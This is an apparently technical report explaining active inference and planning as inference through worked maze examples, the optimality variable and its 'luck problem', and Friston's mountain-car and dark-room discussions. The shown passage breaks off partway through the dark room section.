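# Goals as preferred predictions: active inference and planning as inference

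## Background: rewards, predictions and two kinds of control

Planning as inference and active inference are two theories of how an agent, whether animal or machine, chooses what to do. Both treat choosing an action as a problem of probabilistic inference, like working out what caused a noisy signal. Planning as inference developed in machine learning, among researchers who wanted to use statistical tools for planning. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, chiefly the work of Karl Friston at University College London. It is the more ambitious theory because it holds that perception, learning and action all minimise a single quantity, free energy. Active inference gives the agent a probability distribution over the observations it prefers, rather than the reward used in most other theories of choice, and the agent acts to bring those observations about.

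### A rat at a fork

A hungry rat stands at the foot of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds food, the other an empty bowl, and the rat has to turn left or right.

The *state* is the current situation, which here means where the rat is and which arm holds the food. The rat knows where it is but not where the food is, so part of the state is hidden from it. An *observation* is whatever reaches the rat's senses, such as the sight of food in the bowl. An *action* is a move the rat makes, such as a turn. The term *policy* has two meanings. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state ("at the fork, go left"). In active inference, it is usually a sequence of future actions ("left, then straight on"). *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (van Oostrum, Langer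 and Ay, 2025) points out this conflict in terminology.

The agent's *generative model* is its probabilistic picture of how hidden states change with its actions and how they produce observations. Van Oostrum and colleagues work through a maze of this shape with a simulated agent, and their numbers will do for the rat. At the start the agent gives each arm a probability of 0.5 of being the good one. If it enters the good arm, its model gives a probability of 0.98 to finding the reward, and in the bad arm only 0.02. (Their agent risks a loss in the bad arm. The rat just finds an empty bowl.)

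A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome, such as 1 for food and 0 for no food. The *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, both immediate and later. Before the rat has learned anything, turning left has a value of 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5. Turning right has the same value, so the rat has no reason to prefer either direction.

### Two ways to choose a turn

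If the food stays in the left arm for a few dozen trials, the rat will come to turn left nearly every time, but we can't tell from this how it makes the choice.

It may simply repeat the turn that paid before. This is *model-free control*: the agent stores a value for each action and nudges that value after each result. In a common version the rule is

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r + V' - Q_{\text{old}})$$

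where $Q$ is the stored value of the action, $r$ the reward that arrived, $V'$ the stored value of the state that the action led to (zero here, since the trial ends at the bowl) and $\alpha$ a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the reward prediction error. If "left" stands at 0.90 and the learning rate is 0.1, one more bowl of food lifts it to 0.90 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.91.

The rat may instead work out where each turn leads, which is called *model-based control*. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an agent that uses its model to build a tree of possible actions and outcomes, then adds up the rewards along each branch. This is a short calculation for the trained rat, since turning left leads to food with probability 0.98 and so has a value of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. For longer problems the tree soon becomes unmanageable, because ten left-or-right forks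 in a row already make 1,024 routes.

The two methods give different values when something changes. If the rat eats its fill of the same food, the food becomes worth 0 to it, and the model-based value of turning left drops at once to 0.98 × 0 = 0. The stored value stays at 0.91 until the rat turns left again and finds nothing it wants, and then it falls only to about 0.82. Drummond and Niv (2020) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that the stored value cannot adjust sooner because it is a single running total, and the agent never recorded which part of that total came from the food.

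Psychologists use this difference in a test called outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less appealing, for instance by making the rat ill after eating it. They then measure how much the rat presses when no food arrives, so that it can't learn anything new. In the experiments that Drummond and Niv review, moderately trained rats pressed less and heavily trained rats kept pressing. Psychologists call the first pattern goal-directed and the second habitual, and most modellers interpret them as model-based and model-free control. One animal can show both patterns within seconds. Rats that had learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food kept pressing once they were full, but pulled the chain much less.

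Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018) ran the test at a real fork in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*. Their rats always started from the same arm and found chocolate pellets in the same goal arm, so they could reach the food either by making the same turn each time or by heading for the same spot in the room. The experimenters then started each rat from the opposite side, where the old turn led away from the old spot. Each of the 24 rats did this twice, once after an hour of free access to its ordinary diet and once after an hour of free access to the chocolate pellets. After the ordinary diet, 14 went to the spot and 10 repeated the turn, a split that chance could easily produce. After the pellets, 6 went to the spot and 18 repeated the turn. Heading for the spot, unlike repeating the turn, seems to depend on the rat still wanting the pellets.

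Going to the spot corresponds only loosely to model-based control, and repeating the turn only loosely to model-free control. The pairing fits the history of the maze design, which came out of a dispute in the 1940s between Edward Tolman, who thought that rats learn a map, and the followers of Clark Hull, who thought that they learn responses. According to Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, the dispute ended with the finding that in food-rewarded mazes most rats head for the place after a little training and repeat the turn after a lot. But a rat could plan in terms of turns, or store a value for a place without planning anything, and *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* sets out a hypothesis on which either strategy can be sensitive or insensitive to devaluation. Kosaki's rats show that behaviour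 at a fork can have two sources, but they do not settle which computation lies behind each.

### Belief, surprise and free energy

So far the rat has needed probabilities only to work out rewards. Probability is central to the theories in this report, and explaining them requires some more concepts. The same maze can illustrate all of these.

Suppose that an untrained rat turns left and finds food. How sure should it now be that left is the good arm? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

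$$p(s \mid o) = \frac{p(o \mid s)\,p(s)}{p(o)}$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state (left is the good arm) and $o$ the observation (food). The prior $p(s)$ is 0.5 and the likelihood $p(o \mid s)$ is 0.98. The denominator, the *evidence*, is the model's overall probability of finding food, averaged over which arm is good, which is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5. The updated belief, or *posterior*, is 0.98 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.98.

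*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the evidence, $-\ln p(o)$. For this first bowl of food, it is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. For a trained rat that gives food a probability of 0.98, the surprisal is 0.02 if it finds food and 3.91 if the bowl is empty. Surprisal describes a relation between a model and an observation, so it can be high even if the rat doesn't feel startled.

The evidence takes one line to compute when there are two possible states, but realistic problems require a sum over every combination of hidden causes. In *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise*, for example, a taster who notices citrus would have to work out how probable that aroma is under every combination of grape, region and winemaking technique. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations. The usual solution is to choose an approximate belief $q(s)$ from a simple family and make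 it as close as possible to the exact posterior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a second reason for restricting the family, which is that a limited family of beliefs is a natural model of a reasoner with limited powers.

"As good as possible" calls for a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The standard choice is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

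Suppose the rat has found the food but has not yet revised its belief, so $q$ is still 0.5 for each arm while the correct posterior is 0.98 and 0.02. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.02) = 1.273. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence to about 0.595, so it is not symmetric.

The rat cannot compute its divergence from a posterior that it does not have. What it can compute is the *variational free energy*:

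$$F(q, o) = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(o, s)}$$

The joint probability $p(o, s)$ is the likelihood times the prior, both of which are already in the model. For the unrevised belief, $F$ = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.49) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.966.

The reason for caring about this number appears when one writes the joint probability as $p(s \mid o)\,p(o)$ and splits the logarithm:

$$F(q, o) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s) \,\|\, p(s \mid o)\big) - \ln p(o)$$

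Free energy is divergence plus surprisal, here 1.273 + 0.693 = 1.966. A divergence is never negative. (The proof is short. For any positive number $u$, $\ln u \le u - 1$. Put $u = p/q$ and average over $q$: the right-hand side comes to at most zero, and the left-hand side is minus the divergence.) So free energy can never fall below surprisal, which is what people mean when they call it an upper bound. As the rat's belief improves, the bound tightens:

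| Belief that left is the good arm | Divergence from the posterior | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.273 | 0.693 | 1.966 |
| 0.90 | 0.084 | 0.693 | 0.777 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The values in the surprisal column stay the same because, once the food is in view and with the model held fixed, changing the rat's beliefs doesn't change the probability of that observation. To lower its surprisal, the rat has to act to get a different observation. Active inference starts from this use of action to change observations. Kenny (2025) writes in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that if perceptions are inferences from sensations, then actions can count as ways of fulfilling predictions about future sensations.

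### A goal in the form of a prediction

This report examines the proposal that a theorist can write an agent's goal as a prediction. To turn rewards into probabilities, the theorist takes the exponential of each reward and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.

$$\tilde p(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{r(o')}}$$

With a reward of 1 for food and 0 for an empty bowl, food gets a probability of 0.731 and the empty bowl 0.269. Under this distribution, food has a surprisal of 0.313 and the empty bowl 1.313, so the difference in surprisal equals the difference in reward. For a trained rat, the expected surprisal is 0.333 if it turns left and 1.293 if it turns right. The less surprising turn is also the more rewarding one, and Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) show in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* that this equivalence holds for expected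 reward in general.

The figure of 0.731 is an odd prediction because it doesn't come from counting bowls and would stay the same in a maze with no food. For this reason, Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the preference distribution separate from the generative model. Others build the goal into the model, and much of the later argument depends on how that affects the agent's ordinary beliefs.

The idea comes from two lines of work. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated actions as hidden variables and computed which ones were probable given that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) objected that the number of steps had to be set by hand and that the resulting plan might not earn the most reward. They built a model in which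 the probability of success is proportional to expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The yes-or-no success variable in such models later became known as the optimality variable. In the second line of work, *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) dropped reward altogether. They specified a distribution over desired states, let a simulated agent learn to expect them, and had it act to fulfil its expectations. Later versions of active inference score each policy by its expected free energy, which also favors policies that would give the agent more information.

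Three questions follow, and the rat is enough to state them.

One question is whether the proposal unifies the two kinds of control. A sated rat that works out the consequences of its actions will act differently at a fork from one that repeats its old turn. If both rats are minimising the same quantity, the theory has to explain why they act differently, and preferably also when an animal will switch from one kind of control to the other.

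Another question is whether agents still have desires under this proposal. Philosophers often separate belief from desire by *direction of fit*. If the rat believes that the food is on the left when it is on the right, it should change its belief. Wanting food when the bowl is empty is not a mistake, and the rat should instead change the world, or at least try the other arm. Rosas and colleagues note that classical decision theory keeps this distinction by using probabilities for beliefs and returns (total rewards) for desires. A prediction that serves as a goal has the mathematical form of a belief but seems to guide action as a desire does. It might be a desire in unusual notation, or it might show that agents can act without desires, which would be a problem for the Humean theory that action always needs both.

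It is still unclear whether the proposal explains anything. The exponential recipe works for any finite list of rewards, so whenever a reward can account for an animal's choices, a preferred prediction can too. The two theories therefore predict the same next turn for the rat as a matter of algebra, and choosing between them requires other evidence.

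## Planning as inference: conditioning on success

The untrained rat in the last section found food and used Bayes' rule to infer which arm was good. Planning as inference applies the same rule to an event that has not happened yet. The agent assumes that it will succeed and computes which actions are probable given that success. Toussaint (2009), in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, compares this to perception, with planning inferring a posterior over actions given goals just as perception infers one over states given observations. In this section, a plan is a fixed list of actions, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may give each action a probability.

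### Turning reward into a probability

Nothing in the rat's model of the maze stands for success, so the theorist has to add something that does. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds one yes-or-no variable per time step, the *optimality variable* $O_t$. Its probability of being "yes" depends on the reward at that step:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t, a_t)}$$

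A probability can't exceed 1, so every reward has to be zero or negative. This is a mild restriction, because we can subtract the largest possible reward from every reward without changing which behaviour is best. The rat's rewards of 1 for food and 0 for an empty bowl become 0 and −1. Food then counts as success with probability 1, and an empty bowl with probability 0.37.

Levine concedes that the exponential may look arbitrary at first. Its use becomes clear over several steps. Rewards add up along a route, while the probabilities of separate successes multiply, and the exponential turns the one into the other. The probability of "yes" at every step is therefore the exponential of the total reward. Conditioning on all those "yes" values gives each trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) the probability

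$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \;\propto\; \Big[\,p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]\; e^{\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)}$$

The bracketed term measures how likely the world is to produce that trajectory, given its actions, and the exponential measures how good the trajectory is.

Suppose a rat runs through a maze with two forks in a row, and each turn always leads to the same place. Turning left at the first fork leads to a second fork with a good arm (reward 0) and a bad one (reward −3). Turning right leads to a second fork where both arms have a reward of −1. The first turn itself has a reward of 0, and before any conditioning the rat is equally likely to turn either way at each fork.

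| Route | Total reward | Exponential of reward | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the good arm | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Left, then the bad arm | −3 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Right, then the first arm | −1 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Right, then the second arm | −1 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The rat should turn left with a probability of about 0.59. This preference for the side with the best route is weak, partly because the other side has two acceptable routes.

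### Messages from the future

Listing every route is practical only in a short maze. The usual shortcut in probabilistic models is to pass messages along the chain of time steps. Here the messages run backward from the last step. The message $\beta_t(s, a)$ is the probability of success from step $t$ to the end, if the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The message $\beta_t(s)$ is the same probability before the agent has picked an action:

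$$\beta_t(s, a) = e^{r(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \beta_{t+1}(s'), \qquad \beta_t(s) = \sum_a p(a)\, \beta_t(s, a)$$

In the maze, the calculation starts at the second forks. The two arms on the left have messages of 1 and 0.050, which average to 0.525. That is how often a rat would succeed from there if it picked an arm at random. On the right the average is 0.368. These two numbers are all that the first fork needs. Bayes' rule then gives the action probabilities:

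$$p(a \mid s, O_{t:T} = 1) = \frac{p(a)\, \beta_t(s, a)}{\beta_t(s)}$$

For the left turn this is 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.368) = 0.59, as before, but the rat didn't have to compare whole routes. It also doesn't have to look back at earlier steps, because the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next.

The messages turn out to be values in another form. Write $Q(s,a)$ for $\ln \beta(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ for $\ln \beta(s)$. If each action leads to one certain next state $s'$, taking logarithms turns the recursion into

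$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

after dropping a constant that comes from the uniform action probabilities. The first half is the standard Bellman equation of reinforcement learning, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The second half differs. In the standard equation, the value of a state is the value of its best action, $\max_a Q(s,a)$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum, which is why people call this the *soft* Bellman equation.

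The smoothing has a larger effect at the right junction than at the left. At the left junction, where one arm is far better, the soft value is ln(1 + 0.050) = 0.049, close to the true maximum of 0. At the right junction, it is ln(0.368 + 0.368) = −0.31, well above the maximum of −1, because the second, equally good arm raises the soft value.

The soft equation also changes what the agent maximises. Levine shows that, when outcomes are certain, conditioning on success maximises expected reward plus the *entropy* of the agent's choices, a measure of how random they are (for probabilities $p_i$, it is $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$). In the maze, the mixture in the table has an expected reward of −0.50 and an entropy of 1.08, for a total of 0.58. Always taking the best route scores 0, because its reward and entropy are both 0. Reinforcement learning researchers often want some randomness, because it makes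 a learning agent explore. If they don't, they can divide every reward by a small number, the temperature, before taking exponentials. At a temperature of 0.1, the rat turns left with a probability above 0.999.

### Where the method came from

Researchers had connected inference and control before anyone wrote down an optimality variable. Rudolf Kalman found that for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, finding the best control and estimating a hidden state are the same mathematical problem. Todorov (2008), in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, extended the correspondence to non-linear and discrete systems by relating exponentiated costs to probabilities, though only a subclass of control problems has a counterpart in estimation. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) treats Levine's exponentiated rewards as a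 continuation of Todorov's work.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, made the match exact for one family of problems, which they call KL control. Their agent does not pick from a list of actions. It starts from the *free dynamics* $q$, which describe how the system moves when nobody steers it, and replaces them with new dynamics $p$. It pays a cost $R$ for the states it passes through, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$ as the price of steering. The cheapest choice is

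$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{q(\tau)\, e^{-R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and the total cost comes to $-\ln Z$. Finding the best control is then ordinary inference, and a single backward pass does it.

In one demonstration, Kappen and colleagues used the method to plan moving a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. Each move shifted one block to a neighbouring position. They fixed the first and last arrangements and inferred the moves between. The method gave equal probability to moving the first block left or right, as the problem's symmetry requires. The most probable moves then spread the blocks out, one to each position, before stacking them again.

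Another demonstration showed that temperature can change the goal of a plan as well as its randomness. Two simulated hunters on a small grid could each catch a hare alone or catch a more valuable stag together. At a temperature of 10 they went for the hares, and at 0.1 they cooperated to hunt the stag.

This approach requires the cost of acting to be a divergence from some free dynamics, and many control problems do not have that form. Attias's earlier method needed no such cost and gave actions their own prior probabilities. Toussaint and Storkey replaced his fixed number of steps with a mixture of problems of every length $T$. Each problem gives a reward only on its last step and has a prior probability of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The probability of success in the mixture is then $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected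 discounted reward.

Toussaint and Storkey's algorithm alternates between inferring how probable success is after each action under the current policy and changing the policy to favour the actions that do best. With exact inference, this is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard planning method that uses value functions. They tested it on a maze of 100 by 100 squares in which each move had a 20% chance of going astray. It found the same policy as the standard methods wherever the agent was at all likely to go. It also needed fewer evaluations of the maze, because it used the starting square to rule out regions the agent couldn't reach. They caution against making much of this advantage, since the standard methods could use a similar shortcut.

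Levine's tutorial puts this work into a common form, using the exponential instead of the mixture. It also explains what goes wrong with that form when outcomes are uncertain.

### The luck problem

Suppose an agent can choose either a safe act with a reward of −1 or a gamble that gives 0 or −4 with equal probability. The gamble's expected reward is −2, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the safe act.

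Conditioning on success reverses the ranking of the two acts. The safe act succeeds with probability $e^{-1}$ = 0.37, and the gamble succeeds with probability 0.5 × $e^{0}$ + 0.5 × $e^{-4}$ = 0.51. If the agent was equally likely to choose either act beforehand, its probability of gambling given success is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.37) = 0.58.

Conditioning on success also changes how likely the agent thinks it is to win the gamble. The coin is fair, but given that the agent gambled and succeeded, the probability of the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.509 = 0.98.

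There is no mistake in the arithmetic, and no breach of Bayes' rule. Somebody who became a millionaire overnight may well have bought a lottery ticket, but that is a poor reason to buy one. The posterior answers a question about what probably happened, given a success, and a planner needs to know what would happen after each act. When every act has a certain result the two questions have the same best answer. (The same optimism threatens sequence models that people prompt with a high return and ask for the actions that go with it.)

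If the gamble's possible loss is 1,000 instead of 4, its expected reward falls to −500, but the probability of gambling only drops to 0.576. The losing outcome can't contribute less than zero to the gamble's average probability of success, and the winning outcome still contributes 0.5. Lowering the temperature made the rat in the two-fork maze nearly certain to take the best route, but here it makes the agent more likely to gamble. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent gambles with a probability above 0.999, because the safe act's small loss now counts as almost certain failure.

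This reasoning would be correct in KL control, where the agent can change the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose Kappen's agent has a fair coin whose two sides have costs of 0 and 4. Under the best control, the coin lands on the zero-cost side with probability 0.98, the same figure as before, and the total cost is 0.675, including the penalty for changing the coin's odds. An agent that can load the coin on these terms should do so. Levine describes the luck problem similarly, with the inference treating the agent as having some control over the world's dynamics and a penalty for departing from the true ones. Real agents seldom have that control.

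Toussaint and Storkey's method ranks the two acts correctly because it makes the probability of success proportional to reward. If the rewards are rescaled so that −4 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1, the safe act succeeds with probability 0.75 and the gamble with probability 0.5. One round of Bayes' rule gives the safe act a probability of 0.60, and if the agent uses each posterior as its next prior, the second and third rounds give 0.69 and 0.77. The exponential therefore caused the wrong ranking. Conditioning on success would still make the agent certain that a gamble it took had come out well, but that belief no longer affects the choice.

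### Holding the world's dynamics fixed

Levine's repair keeps the exponential and restricts the inference. The agent looks for an approximate posterior over trajectories, as in the variational method of the last section, but may change only its own action probabilities. The probabilities of what the world does after each action have to stay as they are in the model. Under that constraint the recursion becomes

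$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

with the soft maximum for $V$ as before. The agent now averages the values of possible next states. In the unrepaired version it averaged their exponentials and then took the logarithm, which let one very good outcome swamp the rest. The gamble's value is now −2 and the safe act's −1, so the probability of gambling is $e^{-2}/(e^{-1} + e^{-2})$ = 0.27. The coin stays fair, and lowering the temperature pushes the agent towards the safe act.

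The restriction leaves a gap between free energy and surprisal. If "yes" is the observation, its overall probability is the average of 0.368 and 0.509, or 0.439, so its surprisal is 0.82. The lowest free energy the restricted agent can reach is 1.38, which is 0.56 higher. When the rat inferred which arm was good, improving its belief closed the gap completely. The restricted agent can't close this one, because it would have to believe that the coin is loaded.

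This complicates the claim that planning is just inference. Probability theory gives the agent no reason to stop short of the exact posterior. The agent stops short because it controls its actions but not the coin, a fact about agency that the modeler has to add. Levine calls the first derivation of the repair a little unsatisfying because it leaves the convenient framework, then shows that the repair can also be read as a known kind of approximate inference.

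Rosas and colleagues separate the two things that the exponential had tied together. In their general version of the Bellman equation, one setting governs how the agent combines the values of its own possible actions, and another governs how it combines the outcomes of chance. Both use the same formula, with a weight $\beta$ that can be different for each:

$$\hat F^{\beta}[Z] = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big]$$

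For actions, a weight of 1 gives the soft choice and an infinite weight the ordinary maximum. For chance, a weight of 1 gives the luck problem, and as the weight goes to zero the formula becomes the plain average. Negative weights make bad outcomes count for more, and in the extreme the agent plans for the worst case. Keeping the soft choice of action and changing only the weight on chance gives these results for the gamble:

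| Weight on chance | Value of the gamble (safe act: −1) | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain conditioning) | −0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | −1.80 | 0.31 |
| 0 (dynamics held fixed) | −2.00 | 0.27 |
| −1 (cautious) | −3.32 | 0.09 |

Plain conditioning thus commits the agent to a particular taste for risk, which nobody chose and which depends on the units of reward.

### Which kind of inference is planning?

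"Inference" covers several computations, and researchers who wrote about planning as inference did not all mean the same one. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by treating every common type of inference as a version of one maximisation problem. The solution is a distribution $q$ over states and actions that favours probable, rewarding trajectories, with a bonus for entropy. The types differ only in which entropy is included in the bonus.

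| Type of inference | Entropy that counts at each step | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Next state and action, given the current state | A spread over all trajectories |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | None | The single best trajectory, luck included |
| Marginal MAP | As for marginal, minus the entropy of the action | The best fixed plan |
| Planning | Next state only, given the current state and action | The best policy |

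Levine's soft policies come from marginal inference with the dynamics held fixed, and Attias's plans come from MAP inference. The last row shows a new type of inference, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove matches exact planning. It leaves out the bonus for random action, so the agent takes the best action in each state.

The new weights do not by themselves remove the luck problem. With rewards at their ordinary scale, the gamble is worth −0.68 and the safe act −1, so an agent that always takes the higher-valued option always gambles. The formulation also multiplies the rewards by a number $\lambda$, which solves the problem when it is small enough. This number plays the same role as the weight on chance in the formula of Rosas and colleagues. The objective can be rewritten as expected reward minus a penalty equal to the divergence between the dynamics in $q$ and the true dynamics,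 divided by $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the penalty for any given departure from the true dynamics grows without bound, so in the limit the best $q$ keeps the true dynamics. In the example, the agent switches to the safe act once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.61.

Levine's constraint thus reappears in the limit of very small rewards. Under plain conditioning, rewards this small would leave the agent choosing almost at random. Without a bonus for random action, the agent still picks the better act, however small the rewards become.

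The entropy weights matter most because a plan made in advance can't respond to what happens on the way. Suppose a rat can walk to a bowl that holds food 70% of the time, or to a fork where a light shows which of two arms has the food. If the rat can choose an arm after seeing the light, it is sure to eat at the fork. A planner that must choose the arm beforehand gives the fork only a 50% chance of food, so it sends the rat to the bowl. Marginal MAP and MAP both make this mistake, and MAP also judges each plan by only one way that things might go.

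Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues designed a task to test this blind spot. The agent had to be at a goal on the last of seven time steps. It could leave the environment unchanged, in which case the right final move depended on its position, or use its turns to make the environment easier, so that any move would work but the reward fell from 1 to 0.33. Their own algorithm, *value belief propagation*, left the environment unchanged, made the right final move and earned 1. An idealised planner based on marginal MAP used five moves to make the task easier and earned 0.33, even though it could revise its plan at every step. Perfect MAP inference earned about 0.13 on average.

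They then compared the methods on 5,000 small random problems with varying amounts of randomness in the dynamics. Each problem had only four time steps and two actions, so the exact answer under every type of inference could be computed for comparison. Value belief propagation, although only an approximation, estimated the achievable reward better and chose better next actions than all the other types, including exact marginal MAP, when randomness was high. Exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better when randomness was low. Theory predicts this, because those two types coincide with planning when outcomes are fully certain, so the new algorithm then differs from them only by its approximation errors.

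These tests are more relevant to the ability to react than to luck, because each problem had a single all-or-nothing reward at the end. With only two possible totals, taking exponentials can't change which policy ranks higher. The gamble could reverse the ranking only because it had three different rewards.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also used six sets of ten tasks from a 2011 planning competition. In the four sets with almost no randomness, value belief propagation performed about as well as the best of the older methods. In the two noisier sets, which simulate a computer network and the cellular automaton Game of Life, it clearly outperformed a marginal MAP planner whose design had come second in the 2018 competition. Even those two sets were only mildly random, so the large differences come from the small artificial problems. In all the tests, the algorithms were given the true dynamics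 and rewards rather than having to learn them.

### Where the goal sits

The rat's model of the maze contains arms, bowls and the chance of finding food in each. The optimality variable is added to that model. Without it, the rat would predict the results of its turns just as well but have no reason to prefer any of them. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) regard this separation of goal from model as the main difference from active inference, which usually writes the goal into the model as a prior. They connect the separation with the mainstream view in machine learning that perception should recover an accurate picture of the world and control should then use that picture to plan.

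The model starts with the goal separate from the agent's beliefs about chance, but plain conditioning on success lets the goal change those beliefs. The agent that gambled began with an accurate belief about the coin, and assuming success turned it into something close to wishful thinking. Holding the dynamics fixed prevents this, so the goal affects only the choice of action.

Levine's mathematics does not require the agent to believe that it will succeed. One can drop the optimality variable and weight each state-action pair directly by $e^{r}$, and every result stays the same. This version also removes the need for negative rewards, since a weight, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. The "yes" on which the agent conditions is therefore a convenient way to write down a reward, and the agent need not expect to observe it.

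## Goals as stubborn predictions, and the dark room objection

The earlier form of active inference, by contrast, requires the agent to expect success. The agent predicts the sensations it would have if it were already succeeding, compares them with its actual sensations, and moves to remove the difference. This works only if the agent holds the prediction so firmly that it responds to a mismatch by acting rather than by revising the prediction. Such a prediction is called a *stubborn prediction* or an optimistic prior.

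### How a prediction moves an arm

A person sitting at a table decides to pick up a pencil. According to *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* (Wiese, 2017), the brain first predicts what the person would see and feel if the arm were already reaching out. The predicted feelings belong to *proprioception*, the sense of limb position, which comes from receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints. The predictions are wrong because the arm is still lying on the table, and the difference between the predicted and actual signals is a *prediction error*.

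To move the arm, the brain has to keep its prediction rather than remove the error by accepting that the arm is still. The prediction travels down to the spinal cord, where a mismatch with the signals coming in from the muscle excites the motor neuron. The neuron contracts the muscle through an ordinary reflex arc, the kind of circuit that makes a leg kick when a doctor taps the knee. As the arm moves, the incoming signals change until they match the prediction, and the error disappears along with the drive to move. The brain sends no separate command specifying how hard the muscle should pull. Wiese quotes Adams and colleagues, who wrote in 2013 that these prediction errors "are (or become) motor commands".

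William James similarly proposed in 1890 that the thought of a movement's sensory effects triggers the movement. But people can imagine raising an arm without raising it. In active inference, the difference depends on *precision*, the inverse of variance, which measures how reliable a signal is. The brain weights each prediction error by its estimated precision. The reflex fires when the errors in the spinal cord have a high weight, and the arm stays still when they have a low weight, as when somebody only imagines or watches a movement.

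### A car that expects to arrive

Friston and colleagues applied the same principle in a 2009 simulation of a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley and has to park on the hill to its right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The problem is a useful test because the agent has to move away from its goal before it can reach it.

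Friston and colleagues first added forces to the valley that depended on the car's position and speed, and tuned them so that the car would come to rest at the target without any driving. The agent then went through 16 trials in this valley with its controls switched off. A random push disturbed the car on each trial, and the agent learned how the forces brought it back. Next, the experimenters removed the forces and switched the controls on. The agent still expected the car to move as it had in training. When the car didn't, the prediction error drove the engine, and the car backed up the far slope, ran up to the target and stayed there with a little help from the engine.

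The agent managed this with a false model. It expected forces that no longer existed, and its engine made up for their absence. Friston and colleagues had also switched off further learning during the test. With learning on, the agent might have discovered that the valley had changed and stopped expecting to arrive, so it was the experimenters who made its prediction stubborn. They also chose the goal, and they concede that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* gives the agent a cost function in a later version of the problem.

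Two variations show how the firmness of a prediction affects the car's movement. In one, an unexpected wind blew on the car, but the engine countered it. The car stayed close to its usual path, and the agent never perceived the wind. In the other, the experimenters gradually lowered the precision of the agent's expectations. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more than enough momentum. With lower precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it stopped resisting gravity. Friston and colleagues compared this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease and suggested that dopamine might encode precision, though the simulation did not use data from patients.

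### The dark room

If reducing prediction error is all that an agent does, there seems to be an easier way to do it than climbing hills:

1. An agent acts only to minimise its prediction error.
2. A dark, silent room is almost perfectly predictable.
3. So the agent should go to such a room and stay there.

People and other animals don't live like this, so something in the argument or the theory must be wrong. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, reject the second premise. The paper is a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). The physicist distinguishes two quantities that the objection treats as one: how much the sensations vary, $H(s)$, and how surprising they are on average to a creature with a particular model, $H(s \mid m)$.

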